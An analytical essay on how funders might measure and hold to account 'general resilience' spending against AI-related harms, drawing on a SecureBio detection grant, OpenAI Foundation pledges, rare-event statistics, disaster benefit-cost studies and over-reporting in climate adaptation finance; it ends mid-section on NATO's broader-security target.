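# Measuring and accounting for general resilience spending against AI

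## What is general resilience spending against AI, and what would it mean to hold it to account?

General resilience spending is money meant to reduce harm from many threats at once, including threats nobody has foreseen. In discussions of artificial intelligence, the term covers early-warning systems for epidemics, help for water utilities that cannot afford their own security teams, and teaching the public to spot fabricated videos. Funders expect some harmful uses of AI to get past developers' safeguards, and they want society to be able to cope when that happens. A threat-specific programme, by contrast, aims to stop or limit one named threat. Examples include the campaign that eradicated smallpox and an effort to fix flaws in one kind of software.

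General resilience spending has no obvious test of success, unlike a smallpox campaign, which can be judged by whether people still catch smallpox. Critics complain that it is hard to evaluate, that almost any spending can pass for it, and that large sums can be spent on it without anyone showing that risk went down. Assessing these criticisms requires defining some terms and knowing roughly who is currently spending what.

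### What counts as resilience

Resilience is the ability of a society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a February 2026 expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly defines the "cyber resiliency" of computer systems as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to attacks and failures. The law professors Citron and Eichensehr use that definition as one of their starting points in *Resilience for a Digital Age*.

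People agree less about where resilience stops. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, by a co-author of a formal paper on the subject, treats changing or restricting an AI model as a safeguard, and adaptation as something that mostly happens outside the model. Suppose an AI system can send convincing phishing emails (messages that trick people into handing over passwords) almost unaided. A government can enforce fraud laws more visibly and get better at catching offenders, which the essay calls avoidance. If the emails go out anyway, better spam filters and a warier public are defence. Once a thief has the password, insurance or compensation for the victim is remedy. None of these measures requires access to the model or knowing which model wrote the email.

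The 2026 report also treats resilience as an extra layer on top of technical safeguards. Its examples include incident response plans for cyberattacks, media literacy programmes, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. DNA screening fits a little awkwardly with the others, since it helps prevent a shock by keeping dangerous material from attackers, whereas a response plan helps people get through one. The verb "resist" is broad enough to cover both. But anyone who adds up resilience budgets has to decide whether to count cases like this, and two people doing so in good faith could reach quite different totals.

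### Degrees of breadth

Some resilience measures are broader than others. A vaccine usually works against one pathogen or a few close relatives, while cleaning the air in a building works against many, because a filter does not depend on which virus is present. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has asked for proposals of this broader kind, hoping to cut the amount of pathogen people inhale "by orders of magnitude". It has already supported stockpiles of respiratory protection for workers in critical infrastructure, and research on far-UVC light and glycol vapours, two ways of disinfecting air. These measures protect against many pathogens but not against threats in other fields, such as ransomware.

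Some measures are broader still and belong to no particular field, such as competent public institutions, an educated public, or the habit of keeping a manual fallback for anything that runs on a computer. Citron and Eichensehr mention that in July 2024 a flawed update to a security product, rather than an attack, disrupted flights across the United States. An airline that could still check passengers in on paper would have coped with the flawed update, and would have coped equally with a hostile hack. The fallback protects a critical function, meaning a service that must keep working through a shock (such as hospital care, payments or water supply), whatever causes the shock.

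Success becomes harder to define in advance with each step outward. A laboratory can measure how much virus a lamp removes from a room, and Coefficient Giving's request specifically includes tools for verifying that disinfection works. The nearest equivalent for a health ministry's competence is a resilience index, which combines many indicators into a score for how prepared a place is. Such a score is useful only to the extent that it forecasts performance in a later shock, a property called predictive validity.

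### The case for breadth

Why pay for breadth at all, then? Citron and Eichensehr give three reasons. Resilience measures are more or less neutral between threats, so one investment can serve against several. They look inward, so a country can carry them out without having to change the behaviour of a foreign adversary. And they may be less divisive, since people who disagree about whether a given threat is real can still agree that hospitals need backups. (That last reason is a hope about politics, and they word it cautiously.)

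*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* argues for resilience on the grounds that the alternative, limiting the spread of dangerous capabilities, is weak. Training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper, so there are more and more developers to monitor. Safeguards fail, or users remove them. The skill that helps an attacker find a software flaw also helps the defender find it, so it is hard to block the harm without blocking the benefit. If all this is right, some dangerous capabilities will spread, and a funder who cannot tell which ones has good reason to pay for protection that does not depend on knowing.

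The historical comparisons on this side of the argument are real but prove less than they seem to. The same essay cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 because of seat belts, crumple zones, speed enforcement and changing attitudes to drink-driving, even as the number of vehicles kept rising. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a similar comparison with fire and electricity. In all of these cases people were dying every week, so reformers could count the deaths and see which measures helped, but there is no weekly death count for engineered pandemics.

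### From money to reduced risk

To hold spending to account, a funder has to trace its effects step by step. Money pays for activities, and activities produce outputs, which are what a programme directly delivers, such as people trained or flaws patched. Outputs are supposed to bring about outcomes, which are changes in harm or risk. The final step is a lower overall risk, which is what the public cares about.

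A grant from August 2026 shows each link. The OpenAI Foundation gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio $17.2 million for its Detection division, which reads the genetic material in wastewater and nasal swabs to look for new pathogens. Traditional monitoring checks samples against a list of known threats, so it could miss an engineered pathogen that matches nothing on the list. SecureBio sequences whatever is in the sample, so the work is broad within its field.

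The activities are faster transport of samples, more laboratory automation, and a data pipeline that makes better use of rented computing power. As outputs, SecureBio wants to cut the time from collecting a sample to getting a usable result from fourteen days to three, raise its weekly sequencing to 80 billion read pairs (a read pair is two short stretches read from the ends of one DNA fragment), and take nasal swabs in three more cities. Fourteen days is the baseline, the level measured before the money arrived. Three days within a year is a milestone, a result fixed in advance, with a date, that people can see SecureBio meet or miss.

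The outcome would be that health authorities hear of an outbreak sooner and act sooner. How much that helps depends on how fast the outbreak grows and how officials respond, which the grant does not control. If an unchecked outbreak doubles every three days, a warning eleven days earlier arrives when there are about a thirteenth as many infections. If it doubles every week, the warning arrives when there are about a third as many. If officials wait for hospital cases before acting, the earlier warning makes no difference. SecureBio opens its announcement by saying that detection is only worthwhile if it is fast enough to trigger an effective response.

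Reduced risk is one step further on. Risk is the chance of a bad event multiplied by the harm it would do, and the reduction is how much lower that figure is after the spending than before. As an invented example, if a severe engineered outbreak has a 1-in-100 chance of happening in a given year and would kill a million people, an early-warning system that halved the deaths would save 5,000 lives a year on average. In 99 years out of 100, though, there would be no outbreak and so no saved lives to observe.

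Accountability means that a funder or overseer can see whether the promised results came and can act on what it sees. The Foundation will be able to see whether SecureBio reached its three-day turnaround target, and can then renew the grant, change it or stop it. SecureBio also plans to hire outside consultants to attack its system and look for gaps. However, it names nobody outside to confirm the turnaround time and mentions no consequence for missing the target. This is still a good deal more than grant announcements usually provide, and it shows that a broad programme can have a precise milestone. But the milestone measures only an output, and any claim about effects beyond that rests on argument.

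The same grant also illustrates additionality, the question of whether the spending would have happened without the resilience label or budget. SecureBio says that its laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week but ran well below that because consumables cost too much. If so, the grant pays for sequencing that would not otherwise have happened, at least until another funder paid for it.

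### The OpenAI Foundation's programme

The grant to SecureBio comes from what appears to be the largest pool of money now labelled AI resilience. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that received a 26 percent stake in OpenAI when the company restructured in 2025, a stake worth around $130 billion according to Observer (2026). In October 2025 the Foundation pledged $25 billion to health and AI resilience combined. It had given away about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer.

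Associated Press (2025) reported that December that the Foundation had not said how quickly it would hand out the money. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, gives a fuller account in *Resilience in the age of AI*, but he promises the $25 billion only "in the years ahead" and still gives a single figure for both fields. Because the pledge has no date and no separate share for resilience, an observer in 2030 could not tell whether the Foundation had kept the resilience part. The nearer commitments are more definite. Zaremba expects the Foundation to invest more than $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year, and he wrote that it was finalising more than $130 million in first grants for AI resilience, about half of one percent of the joint pledge.

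Zaremba divides the work into four areas. Bio-resilience targets engineered pandemics and favours measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. Cyber-resilience will concentrate on important organisations that cannot spend as much on defence as large companies. Funding for AI model safety goes to independent evaluation of models and research on keeping them under human control. The fourth area is the effect of AI on young people, starting with independent research into where AI helps or harms their development.

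Model safety fits awkwardly within resilience spending. The 2026 report describes resilience as a complement to technical safeguards, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* places it mostly outside the model. Better alignment research may be an excellent use of the money, but resilience is meant to be a backup for it. The boundary with economic work is also loose. In a footnote, Zaremba places the economic effects of AI inside "the broader AI resilience agenda", although the Foundation runs that work as a separate programme. That programme is worth $250 million, according to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, a Russian-language article that relays Reuters. Including it brings the Foundation's early resilience money to more than $380 million. Without it or model safety, the total falls below the $130 million, whatever that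 figure turns out to be.

Zaremba promised to publish the first grants soon. On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still linked to his original essay for the latest on AI resilience, and judging by their titles, none of the page's six news items from August and September listed resilience grants. The Foundation moved faster on health. In *Public Data for Health*, published in September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets and described several of the projects by name. The most detailed public account of a resilience grant comes from its recipient, SecureBio.

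The Foundation's wealth also rises and falls with the value of a company whose products create some of the risks in question. This affects SecureBio directly, because another of its teams tests AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological danger. SecureBio says the two teams have separate leadership and budgets, the grant can pay only for detection, and the money places no limits on what anyone there may publish. These are sensible protections against direct pressure, but it is harder to check whether they also keep SecureBio from gradually becoming softer on a generous funder.

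OpenAI, the company, spends under headings similar to the Foundation's, and readers can easily confuse the two. In September 2026 the company committed $1 billion to help defenders of water systems, electric grids, community banks and others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026) explains that this is credit against OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use up within six months, unlike money the Foundation might give in cash. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (May 2026) applies "resilience" to vetted access to one of the company's models for people working on biological defence. Its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (August 2026) applies the word to grants for 14 outside projects on economic opportunity and resilience.

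### The evidence so far, and the charges

The 2026 report describes current AI resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested". It finds that funding and data collection have grown since January 2025, but calls these efforts preliminary. Because the measures are largely untested, some may work very well, but funders have very little evidence about which ones do.

That verdict is about as close as the AI literature comes to the criticism that resilience spending is hard to evaluate. The criticism is older outside AI. Auditors have made it of American homeland-security grants, where agencies could list the equipment they had bought but struggled to show how much safer it had made anyone. Evaluation may be even harder for AI, because the threats keep changing and the most serious ones have not yet happened.

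An organisation can relabel existing or unrelated spending as "resilience" without changing what it does. Climate finance researchers have repeatedly accused governments of similar relabelling when they count ordinary development projects as adaptation to climate change. The same could happen with AI, because OpenAI and its Foundation now use "resilience" for a wide range of things, though that alone does not prove that anyone has done it. A grant for youth research or a credit for security software may be new money for new work. The test is additionality, or whether the spending goes beyond what would have happened anyway, and outsiders can apply it only if they know what the organisation was spending before.

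The remaining criticism, that resilience programmes absorb money without demonstrated results, also comes mainly from disaster and security spending. It differs from the complaint about evaluation because a programme that could be evaluated may still run for years without anyone doing so. AI resilience funding is too new for this criticism to be fair. The Foundation has not yet paid out most of the money it pledged, and SecureBio's three-day target is not due until about August 2027.

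## Why is it hard to show that broad resilience spending reduces risk?

By about August 2027, SecureBio will know whether it can turn a sample into a usable result in three days, but it will probably not know whether the faster result has saved anyone. Most resilience programmes have the same problem. The harm they prevent never happens, the worst events are rare, several defences work at once, and the threat changes while the programme runs. Each of these makes it hard to show reduced risk in a different way, and only some of the difficulty comes from the breadth of the spending.

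### Harm that never happened

To measure what a programme prevented, a funder would have to compare the world with the programme to the same world without it, and only one of those worlds exists. Doctors face the same problem with every patient. They work around it with randomised trials, which give a treatment's average effect by comparing a group that receives it with a similar group that does not. But according to *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a paper on medical treatments, a trial shows how outcomes are spread under each treatment, not what both treatments would have done to the same patient, so evidence that a treatment harms people exists only for a population.

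The effect of a national resilience programme is hard to measure because there is no identical country without one to compare against. Funders can sometimes split a programme up. For example, a fund for 400 water utilities could pick 200 at random to help first, then compare intrusions at the two groups. This would work for minor intrusions, which happen often enough for a difference to show, but the funder would learn very little about the programme's effect on the kind of attack that cuts off a city's water once in a generation.

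Individual success stories can make resilience spending look more effective than it is. Suppose patients die only when a hospital's backup generator is faulty and an attack also cuts the power, and suppose such attacks are much rarer than faulty generators. After a disaster, an inquiry could truthfully conclude that a working generator would have saved those patients. Yet at nearly every other hospital with a faulty generator, the fault made no difference because no attack came. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) uses an example with this structure to argue for measuring how much changing the cause changes the chance of the bad outcome over many cases. For a funder, the equivalent is the average effect of repairing generators across all hospitals, which is much smaller than the inquiry would suggest but may still justify the cost.

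### Too few events to count

Suppose a society has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe each year. A resilience programme that halved this to 1 percent would be an enormous success. Over 1,000 years, we would expect 20 catastrophes without the programme and 10 with it.

The actual count would vary by chance, so an evaluator needs a rule, such as declaring success if there are 12 catastrophes or fewer. If the programme did nothing, there would still be 12 or fewer about 4 percent of the time, which is the test's false-positive rate. If the programme halved the risk, there would be 12 or fewer about 79 percent of the time, which is the test's power. In the other 21 percent of cases, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the programme had failed.

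Researchers running an ordinary trial usually aim for error rates of about this size. Reaching them here would take 1,000 years, and that estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the underlying risk stays constant throughout and that the evaluator already knows it was 2 percent at the start.

Over periods that a funder might care about, the evidence is very weak. A society with a 2 percent yearly risk of catastrophe has a 36 percent chance of getting through 50 years without one. If the programme halves the yearly risk to 1 percent, that chance is 61 percent. So if you started with even odds that the programme had worked, 50 years without a catastrophe should raise your estimate only to about 62 percent, and ten years to about 53 percent. A catastrophe in the first decade would be stronger evidence, but it would still leave about a one-in-three chance that the programme had halved the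 risk.

Collecting more data doesn't help unless the data contain more events. In simulations from *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025), two standard statistical tests had a power of 0.5 to 0.6 when the number of rare events stayed fixed, however many uneventful observations the researchers added. When the number of events reached 500, every test had a power of 1. A health ministry that logs the state of every hospital every day will soon have millions of records, but if they contain few events, they may be no more useful than a handful for showing that spending reduces risk.

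Outcome data from one society cannot show whether a programme has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Pooling data from 50 countries over 20 years gives 1,000 country-years, but the countries would need to run similar programmes and their catastrophes would need to be independent. A pandemic hits most countries at once, so 50 countries might supply only one event between them.

A better objection is that much of the harm from AI may not be rare. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) expects a future of "normal AI accidents", an idea borrowed from Charles Perrow's work on complex technology. Each incident would cost millions to billions of dollars, well short of a national catastrophe, but they would be frequent enough for the costs to add up. If a country had 20 such incidents a year and a programme cut them to 10, the test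 described above would take one year instead of 1,000. Resilience to accidents of this size could become quite measurable if people report them consistently.

It is much less clear that success against mid-sized incidents carries over to the largest ones. The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), a large US study of the value of preparing buildings for disasters, describes how the 1994 Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles started about 110 fires. Engines outnumbered fires, so the fires spread little, and each caused an average of about $273,000 in property losses. For a hypothetical magnitude 7.0 earthquake near San Francisco, one of the study's engineers estimated 668 fires and about $45 million in losses per fire, 165 times as much, because fires that nobody is free to fight spread to other buildings. Someone judging fire services by their record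 at Northridge would not have foreseen losses on that scale.

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Because that data would take centuries to collect, funders have to decide on some other basis.

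### Several defences, one result

When a society comes through a shock well, several defences have usually helped. Bengio and colleagues describe this layering as a way to avoid depending too heavily on any single measure, but layering also makes it hard to tell how much each defence contributed.

Suppose criminals launch 100 attacks. Staff training stops half of them, and software filters stop half of the rest, so 25 succeed and the two defences together stop 75. The number credited to the training depends on the comparison. Compared with having only the filters, which would let 50 attacks succeed, adding the training stops 25. Compared with having no defences, it stops 50. The same is true of the filters. If a different funder pays for each defence and both report the higher figure, their combined total will be 100 attacks stopped, although only 75 were. If both report the lower figure,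 the total will be 50.

Both methods are valid, but they answer different questions. A funder deciding whether to renew the training needs the smaller figure, because the filters will still be there. When two defences reinforce each other, it is even harder to credit the benefit to either one. The National Institute of Building Sciences' team includes a separate term in its equations for this interaction. A firm with a strong building, secured equipment and an up-to-date continuity plan is likely to reopen faster than a firm with only one or two of them, and that gain comes from having all three together.

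Blame for failures is similarly hard to assign. Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed disrupted because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An evaluator who judged the airports' preparations by counting delayed flights would have blamed them for problems with road and rail.

### A baseline that goes stale

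A before-and-after comparison shows a programme's effect only if the threat would have stayed the same without it. Suppose a group of utilities suffers 100 successful break-ins a year and joins a security programme. Over the next two years the number of attacks doubles, and the utilities suffer 130 break-ins a year. The programme appears to have failed because break-ins rose by 30 percent. But without it there would have been 200, so it prevented 35 percent of them. If attackers had lost interest instead, break-ins would have fallen even if the programme did nothing, and it would have appeared to work.

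It is especially hard to show that resilience spending reduces risks from AI because the technology changes substantially before most programmes finish. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A three-year grant that set its baseline using the weaker systems would end up measuring its results against an outdated threat.

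Natural hazards change too, and the National Institute of Building Sciences' team tried to account for this by using projections of rising sea levels and letting the number of buildings grow over time. They also assumed that a building's vulnerability to a given wind or flood stays constant, reasoning that changes in materials such as concrete are small compared with the other uncertainties. This is reasonable for concrete, but less so for defenses against attackers, who can learn to get around them. A spam filter that stops 90 percent of malicious emails this year may stop far fewer next year.

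Bengio and colleagues warn that well-meant resilience research could add to the threat, because the skill of finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. The building study's team could state that every mitigation measure has some benefit, so the benefit-cost ratio is always above zero. But some AI resilience tools might do more harm than good.

### Modelling the benefit

The standard way around these difficulties is to calculate the benefit from its parts instead of waiting to observe it. In the simplest version, the yearly benefit is the event's annual frequency times the loss per event times the share of that loss the programme avoids.

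The National Institute of Building Sciences' study is probably the best-known calculation of this kind for disasters. Its team started with the buildings exposed to a hazard and their value. For each severity of the hazard, such as each wind speed, they estimated how often it occurs at a given place and how much damage it does to each type of building. They added this up over all severities to get an expected yearly loss, which includes deaths, injuries, post-traumatic stress and interrupted business as well as repairs. They then repeated the calculation for the same building with stronger fixings or a higher floor. The yearly benefit was the reduction in expected loss.

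Finally, they converted the future savings into today's money at a discount rate of 2.2 percent a year and divided by the cost. A hypothetical measure that costs $7,000 and saves $1,000 a year for 75 years would have savings worth about $36,700 today at that rate, or about $5 for every $1 spent. At 7 percent, a rate that the US government's budget office has used, the same savings would be worth about $14,200, or $2 for every $1. They found that the measures they studied remained worthwhile at the government's higher rates, but the ratios depend heavily on the rate chosen.

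The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a set of fact sheets, summarises the results by hazard. The figures are dollars of future loss avoided per dollar spent, and a dash means the team gave no estimate.

| Hazard | Adopting 2018 building codes (compared with 1990-era design) | Going beyond the 2015 codes | Federal mitigation grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| River flooding | 6 | 5 | 7 |
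| Hurricane surge | – | 7 | – |
| Wind | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Earthquake | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Wildfire at the edge of towns | – | 4 | 3 |
| Overall | 11 | 4 | 6 |

These impressive returns deserve some scrutiny because nobody can check most of them against what happened. Federal wind grants cost $13.6 billion and, according to the study team, will eventually save $70 billion. But $62 billion of that is avoided deaths, injuries and trauma, and the remaining $8 billion would not cover the cost. The grants look good because of the value the team placed on lives and the number of lives it expects shutters and safe rooms to save, though both choices may well be right. The National Institute of Building Sciences also lists the International Code Council, which writes the building codes, among the funders of earlier editions. According to the study's notice, funders' input was "merely informative". I see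 no particular reason to doubt that, but readers have to take more on trust when there is no outcome to compare with the estimate.

The 2019 team acknowledges that a benefit-cost ratio does not show how likely anyone is to need the measure, because the ratio averages over big disasters, small ones and none at all. A town may pay for stronger roofs and never be hit by a hurricane. People also apply such ratios to measures they don't cover. The 2005 edition found that federal disaster-agency grants saved $4 for every $1 spent, and others used that figure to justify every kind of mitigation. The 2019 team declined to publish a single combined number, partly to avoid confusion. Citing "six to one" in support of AI resilience would also apply a ratio to spending it doesn't cover.

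The calculation depends on knowing how often hazards strike and what damage they do, and for natural hazards people have long records of both. After the Northridge earthquake, the gas company counted 2,500 overturned water heaters and the fire department counted 21 fires that they caused. That gives a 0.84 percent chance that a toppled heater starts a building fire, which the team could use to value a strap that holds the heater up. The study also uses wind speeds expected once in 700 years, far longer than anyone has measured wind in the United States, but engineers can extrapolate from many smaller storms that obey the same physics.

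For AI, the first number in the calculation, how often the harm occurs, is mostly missing. Bengio and colleagues find that systematic data on how common and how severe AI-related harms are remain limited for most risks. Nobody has reliable figures, for example, on how often an AI-assisted attack of a given size hits a hospital. A modeller can still estimate the number by asking experts or borrowing from ordinary cybercrime, but the result will be at least as uncertain as that guess. Even for natural hazards, the fact sheets list continuity plans and government warning systems among the measures whose value is still uncertain, and those are closer to broad resilience than a stronger roof is.

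### How much weight to put on each threat

A broad programme needs an estimate of this kind for every threat it covers, and its total benefit depends on how much of the expected harm comes from each threat. Suppose a programme costs $500 million a year and helps hospitals, banks and utilities keep manual fallbacks and recovery plans. Suppose it avoids 15 percent of the harm from cyberattacks, 5 percent of the harm from AI-enabled fraud and 1 percent of the harm from engineered pandemics. Suppose also that everyone agrees on those percentages and on a total expected harm of $10 billion a year from all threats, but disagrees about how much of that harm comes from each one.

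| View of the threats | Cyberattack | Fraud | Engineered pandemic | Unforeseen | Harm avoided per year | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly cyber | $7bn | $1bn | $2bn | – | $1,120m | $2.20 |
| Mixed | $3bn | $3bn | $4bn | – | $640m | $1.30 |
| Mostly pandemic | $1bn | $1bn | $8bn | – | $280m | $0.60 |
| Mostly pandemic, with some unforeseen | $1bn | $1bn | $6bn | $2bn | $560m | $1.10 |

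Someone who worries mainly about cyberattacks will think this programme is excellent, while someone who worries mainly about pandemics will think it is a waste of money. They disagree about which risk matters more, not about the arithmetic, so no audit of the programme could show who is right.

In the last row, the pandemic worrier moves $2 billion to threats that nobody has foreseen and assumes that the programme avoids 15 percent of that harm, as it does for cyberattacks. The benefit doubles and the programme pays for itself. Protection against unforeseen threats is a large part of the case for general resilience, so setting that column to zero would be unfair. But nobody can get either number from records, and a funder who wants the programme to look worthwhile can always choose a figure that makes it look that way.

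### Do narrow programmes escape?

Narrow programmes mostly face the same difficulty. A programme that targeted only engineered pandemics and halved a 2 percent yearly risk would need 1,000 years to prove it, as long as a broad programme with the same effect. Earthquake codes deal with a single hazard, and the National Institute of Building Sciences still had to model their benefit. The effects of narrow programmes are also hard to separate from those of other defences, and their baselines go out of date just as fast. The smallpox campaign could show results more because smallpox killed people every year than because the campaign had a narrow target.

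Whether outcome data can help depends on how often the harm happens. Offline backups are a fairly broad measure that helps after a ransomware attack, a fire or a botched update, and these happen often enough for an evaluator to compare organisations that have backups with those that don't. Breadth can even make evaluation easier. A fallback that works against ten independent threats, each with a 2 percent yearly chance, gets used about once every five years, compared with once every fifty for a fallback against only one of them. This cuts the 1,000-year test to 100 years, which is still far too long for a grant-maker.

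The benefit of protecting against several hazards at once can be estimated when the frequency of each hazard is known. For example, tying a manufactured home to its foundations protects it against both wind and earthquakes. The building study's method calculates the avoided loss for each hazard separately, weights it using what is known about how often storms and earthquakes occur, and adds the results.

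To judge whether a broad programme against AI threats worked, an evaluator has to weigh the threats against each other, and nobody knows the right weights. The evaluator of a narrow programme can measure how much it cut one kind of harm, and needs such weights only to compare it with another programme. Funding a narrow programme is still a bet on which threats matter most, and Bengio and colleagues note that it is hard to design targeted measures without knowing which risks are most likely or serious. But that bet is easy to see, because the programme's name usually identifies the threat. In a broad programme, the bet is in the weights used to estimate success, where an overseer may not notice it, and unforeseen threats leave more room for such assumptions.

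A funder can avoid some of this difficulty by not adding the threats together. The building study gives a separate ratio for each hazard, and a resilience programme could also publish the share of harm it expects to avoid for each threat it names, so that readers can apply their own weights. Testing directly whether a hospital keeps running on its fallback would not need weights either. Unforeseen threats would still have no estimate of their own, and a funder who pays for protection against them has to say so and defend it as a judgement.

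## How easily can other spending be relabelled as resilience?

Other spending is easy to relabel as resilience because spending that protects against almost anything is hard to tell apart from spending in general. Relabelling usually starts with a promise to spend a certain amount on something. If there is no fixed test for what counts, and whoever made the promise also decides which projects qualify, they can keep the promise by reclassifying existing projects, which costs much less than starting new ones.

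Some questionable resilience labels are worse than others. Suppose a health ministry has promised to spend more on resilience and reports a $10 million hospital wing. If the wing does nothing to keep the hospital running in a crisis, the label is false. If $500,000 of the money buys a backup generator, reporting the full $10 million exaggerates the resilience spending. The ministry might instead report the wages of extra nurses, who treat ordinary patients every day and would also be there in a pandemic. This overlap is honest because the nurses serve both purposes, but there is no correct share of their wages to count.

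If a ministry meets a resilience promise by counting nurses it would have hired anyway, the promise has not made the country any better protected, even though every figure the ministry reported is true.

### Climate adaptation finance

Researchers have measured relabelling most thoroughly in climate adaptation finance, the money that rich countries give or lend to help poorer ones cope with climate change. In 2009 the rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action by 2020, balanced between adaptation and cutting emissions, but they did not agree on what would count. Most of these countries base their reports on the "Rio markers", a scoring system of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries (Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues, 2017, *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*).

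Under this system, the donor country scores each of its aid projects 2, 1 or 0. A 2 means that adaptation is the project's principal objective and that, in theory, the donor would not have funded it without that objective. A 1 means that the project mainly serves another purpose, but the donor designed or adjusted it partly with adaptation in mind. A 0 means that the project does not target adaptation. The OECD designed the markers to show how far aid agencies were taking the climate into account, not to check whether governments had kept a financial promise. Its staff review the scores only occasionally.

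The score covers the whole project, even if only part of it concerns adaptation. Suppose a donor spends $100 million on a road, including $5 million for bigger drains to cope with heavier rain, and scores it 1. Most donors scale down the cost of such projects before reporting it, but each chooses its own percentage, from 0 to 100. The amount reported for this road could therefore be anything from nothing to $100 million, although the adaptation cost $5 million. A project can also score 2 on several markers, such as adaptation and biodiversity, and so count towards several promises.

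Weikmans and colleagues read the title and description of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation for 2012 and rescored each one by hand. They found that 3,444 of them (66 percent) did not explicitly target adaptation. One of these was the redevelopment of a holiday resort on the Pacific island of Niue. A further 439 projects had descriptions with too little detail to judge. The donors had claimed $10.1 billion, but the projects that passed the rescoring came to $2.35 billion.

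The team accepted somewhat under two thirds of the projects that donors had scored 2, but only about one in nine of those scored 1. A likely reason is that to score a project 2, donors must ask whether they would have funded it without its climate aim, while a 1 requires only that someone considered the climate.

These figures show how many adaptation labels the donors' published descriptions supported, which may differ from how many projects really concerned adaptation. The descriptions were short, and the officials who did the original scoring may have known more. The team had the resources for only one round of coding, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have agreed. However, the OECD's rules require donors to state the adaptation objective in the project's documents, and other studies have found similar results. Weikmans and colleagues list three earlier studies that rejected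 between 60 and 70 percent of projects, and a review of Sweden's aid that found only half of its adaptation labels correct.

Much of the mislabelling looks more like confusion than fraud. Of the rejected projects, 56 percent were environmental projects with no adaptation component, perhaps because coders treated any environmental project as adaptation. Another 28 percent had no apparent connection with adaptation, emissions or the environment. But incentives probably matter too. Weikmans and colleagues cite Michaelowa and Michaelowa, who found that over-labelling was related to political pressure on governments to act on the climate, measured by factors such as green parties' representation in parliament.

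Hattle's *Climate Adaptation Finance* (2021), a study for the aid charity CARE, covered fewer projects in more depth. Organisations in Ethiopia, Ghana, Nepal, the Philippines, Uganda and Vietnam helped assess 112 projects launched between 2013 and 2017, for which donors had reported $6.2 billion of adaptation finance. For each project, the assessors checked whether the documents described a climate risk and stated an intention to address it, and whether the activities were directly linked to it. They used the answers to estimate how much of the money went to adaptation, and concluded that donors had over-reported by $2.6 billion, or 42 percent, and under-reported by $0.2 billion.

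The sample was not random, since it included the ten largest projects in each country, and nine large projects backed by Japan and the World Bank account for about two thirds of the over-reporting. It is therefore risky to apply the 42 percent to adaptation finance worldwide, as Hattle does. CARE also campaigns for more adaptation money. But the individual cases are still informative, whatever the right total is.

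Spending on other goals can be falsely labelled as resilience. Japan reported the entire $282 million it lent for the Nhat Tan bridge, which links central Hanoi with its airport, as adaptation finance. In 2019 Japan's aid agency confirmed to CARE that the project had not targeted adaptation, but it did not commit to correcting the figure.

The World Bank counted too much of a housing project in Nepal as adaptation. After the 2015 earthquakes, it committed $500 million to rebuilding houses and reported $428 million of that as adaptation. Some of the money did help the new houses withstand floods and storms. But Hattle points out that the Bank's figure implies spending about $500 on rebuilding each house and $3,000 on climate-proofing it. The assessors put the adaptation share at about $100 million.

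The disagreement over the Bank's food and cash programme in Ethiopia is harder to settle. The Bank reported $313 million of the programme as adaptation and the assessors accepted $206 million, partly because handing out food in a drought does not make people less vulnerable to the next one. That is a fair reading of "adaptation", but resilience also includes absorbing a shock and recovering from it, so someone classifying the same programme as resilience could reasonably count all the food.

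Stricter rules seem to help somewhat. Development banks are supposed to report only the incremental cost of adaptation, which in the road example is the $5 million for drains. Japan counted the full cost of any project that scored 1 or 2. By Hattle's figures, the World Bank over-reported about 34 percent of what it claimed and Japan about 66 percent. They funded different projects, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. The World Bank's share is still large, given that it follows some of the best rules available.

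The problem has continued since then. Oxfam, which like CARE is a campaigning organisation, examined 15 Asian Development Bank projects in *Unaccountable Adaptation*. These made up 43 percent of the adaptation finance the bank reported for 2021 and 2022, and Oxfam found potential over-reporting of 44 percent on average. In *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid*, Wood and Leng found that Australia's reported climate aid had risen since 2018 while its total aid had not. Reported climate aid rose because officials claimed a rapidly growing share of projects as adaptation from 2019 onwards. Devpolicy's *Assessing Australia's climate adaptation aid*, a post about the same study, notes that nobody audits what countries report to the OECD. Relabelling is an obvious possible explanation for the rise, but the figures would look the same if Australia had redesigned its existing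 aid around the climate.

### NATO's 1.5 percent

NATO has since attached a much larger sum to similarly loose terms. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, its members committed to investing 5 percent of GDP a year in defence by 2035. According to NATO, at least 3.5 percent of GDP must go to core defence, which has an agreed definition, and members agreed to submit annual plans showing how they will get there. Members will also "account for" up to 1.5 percent of GDP for broader security.

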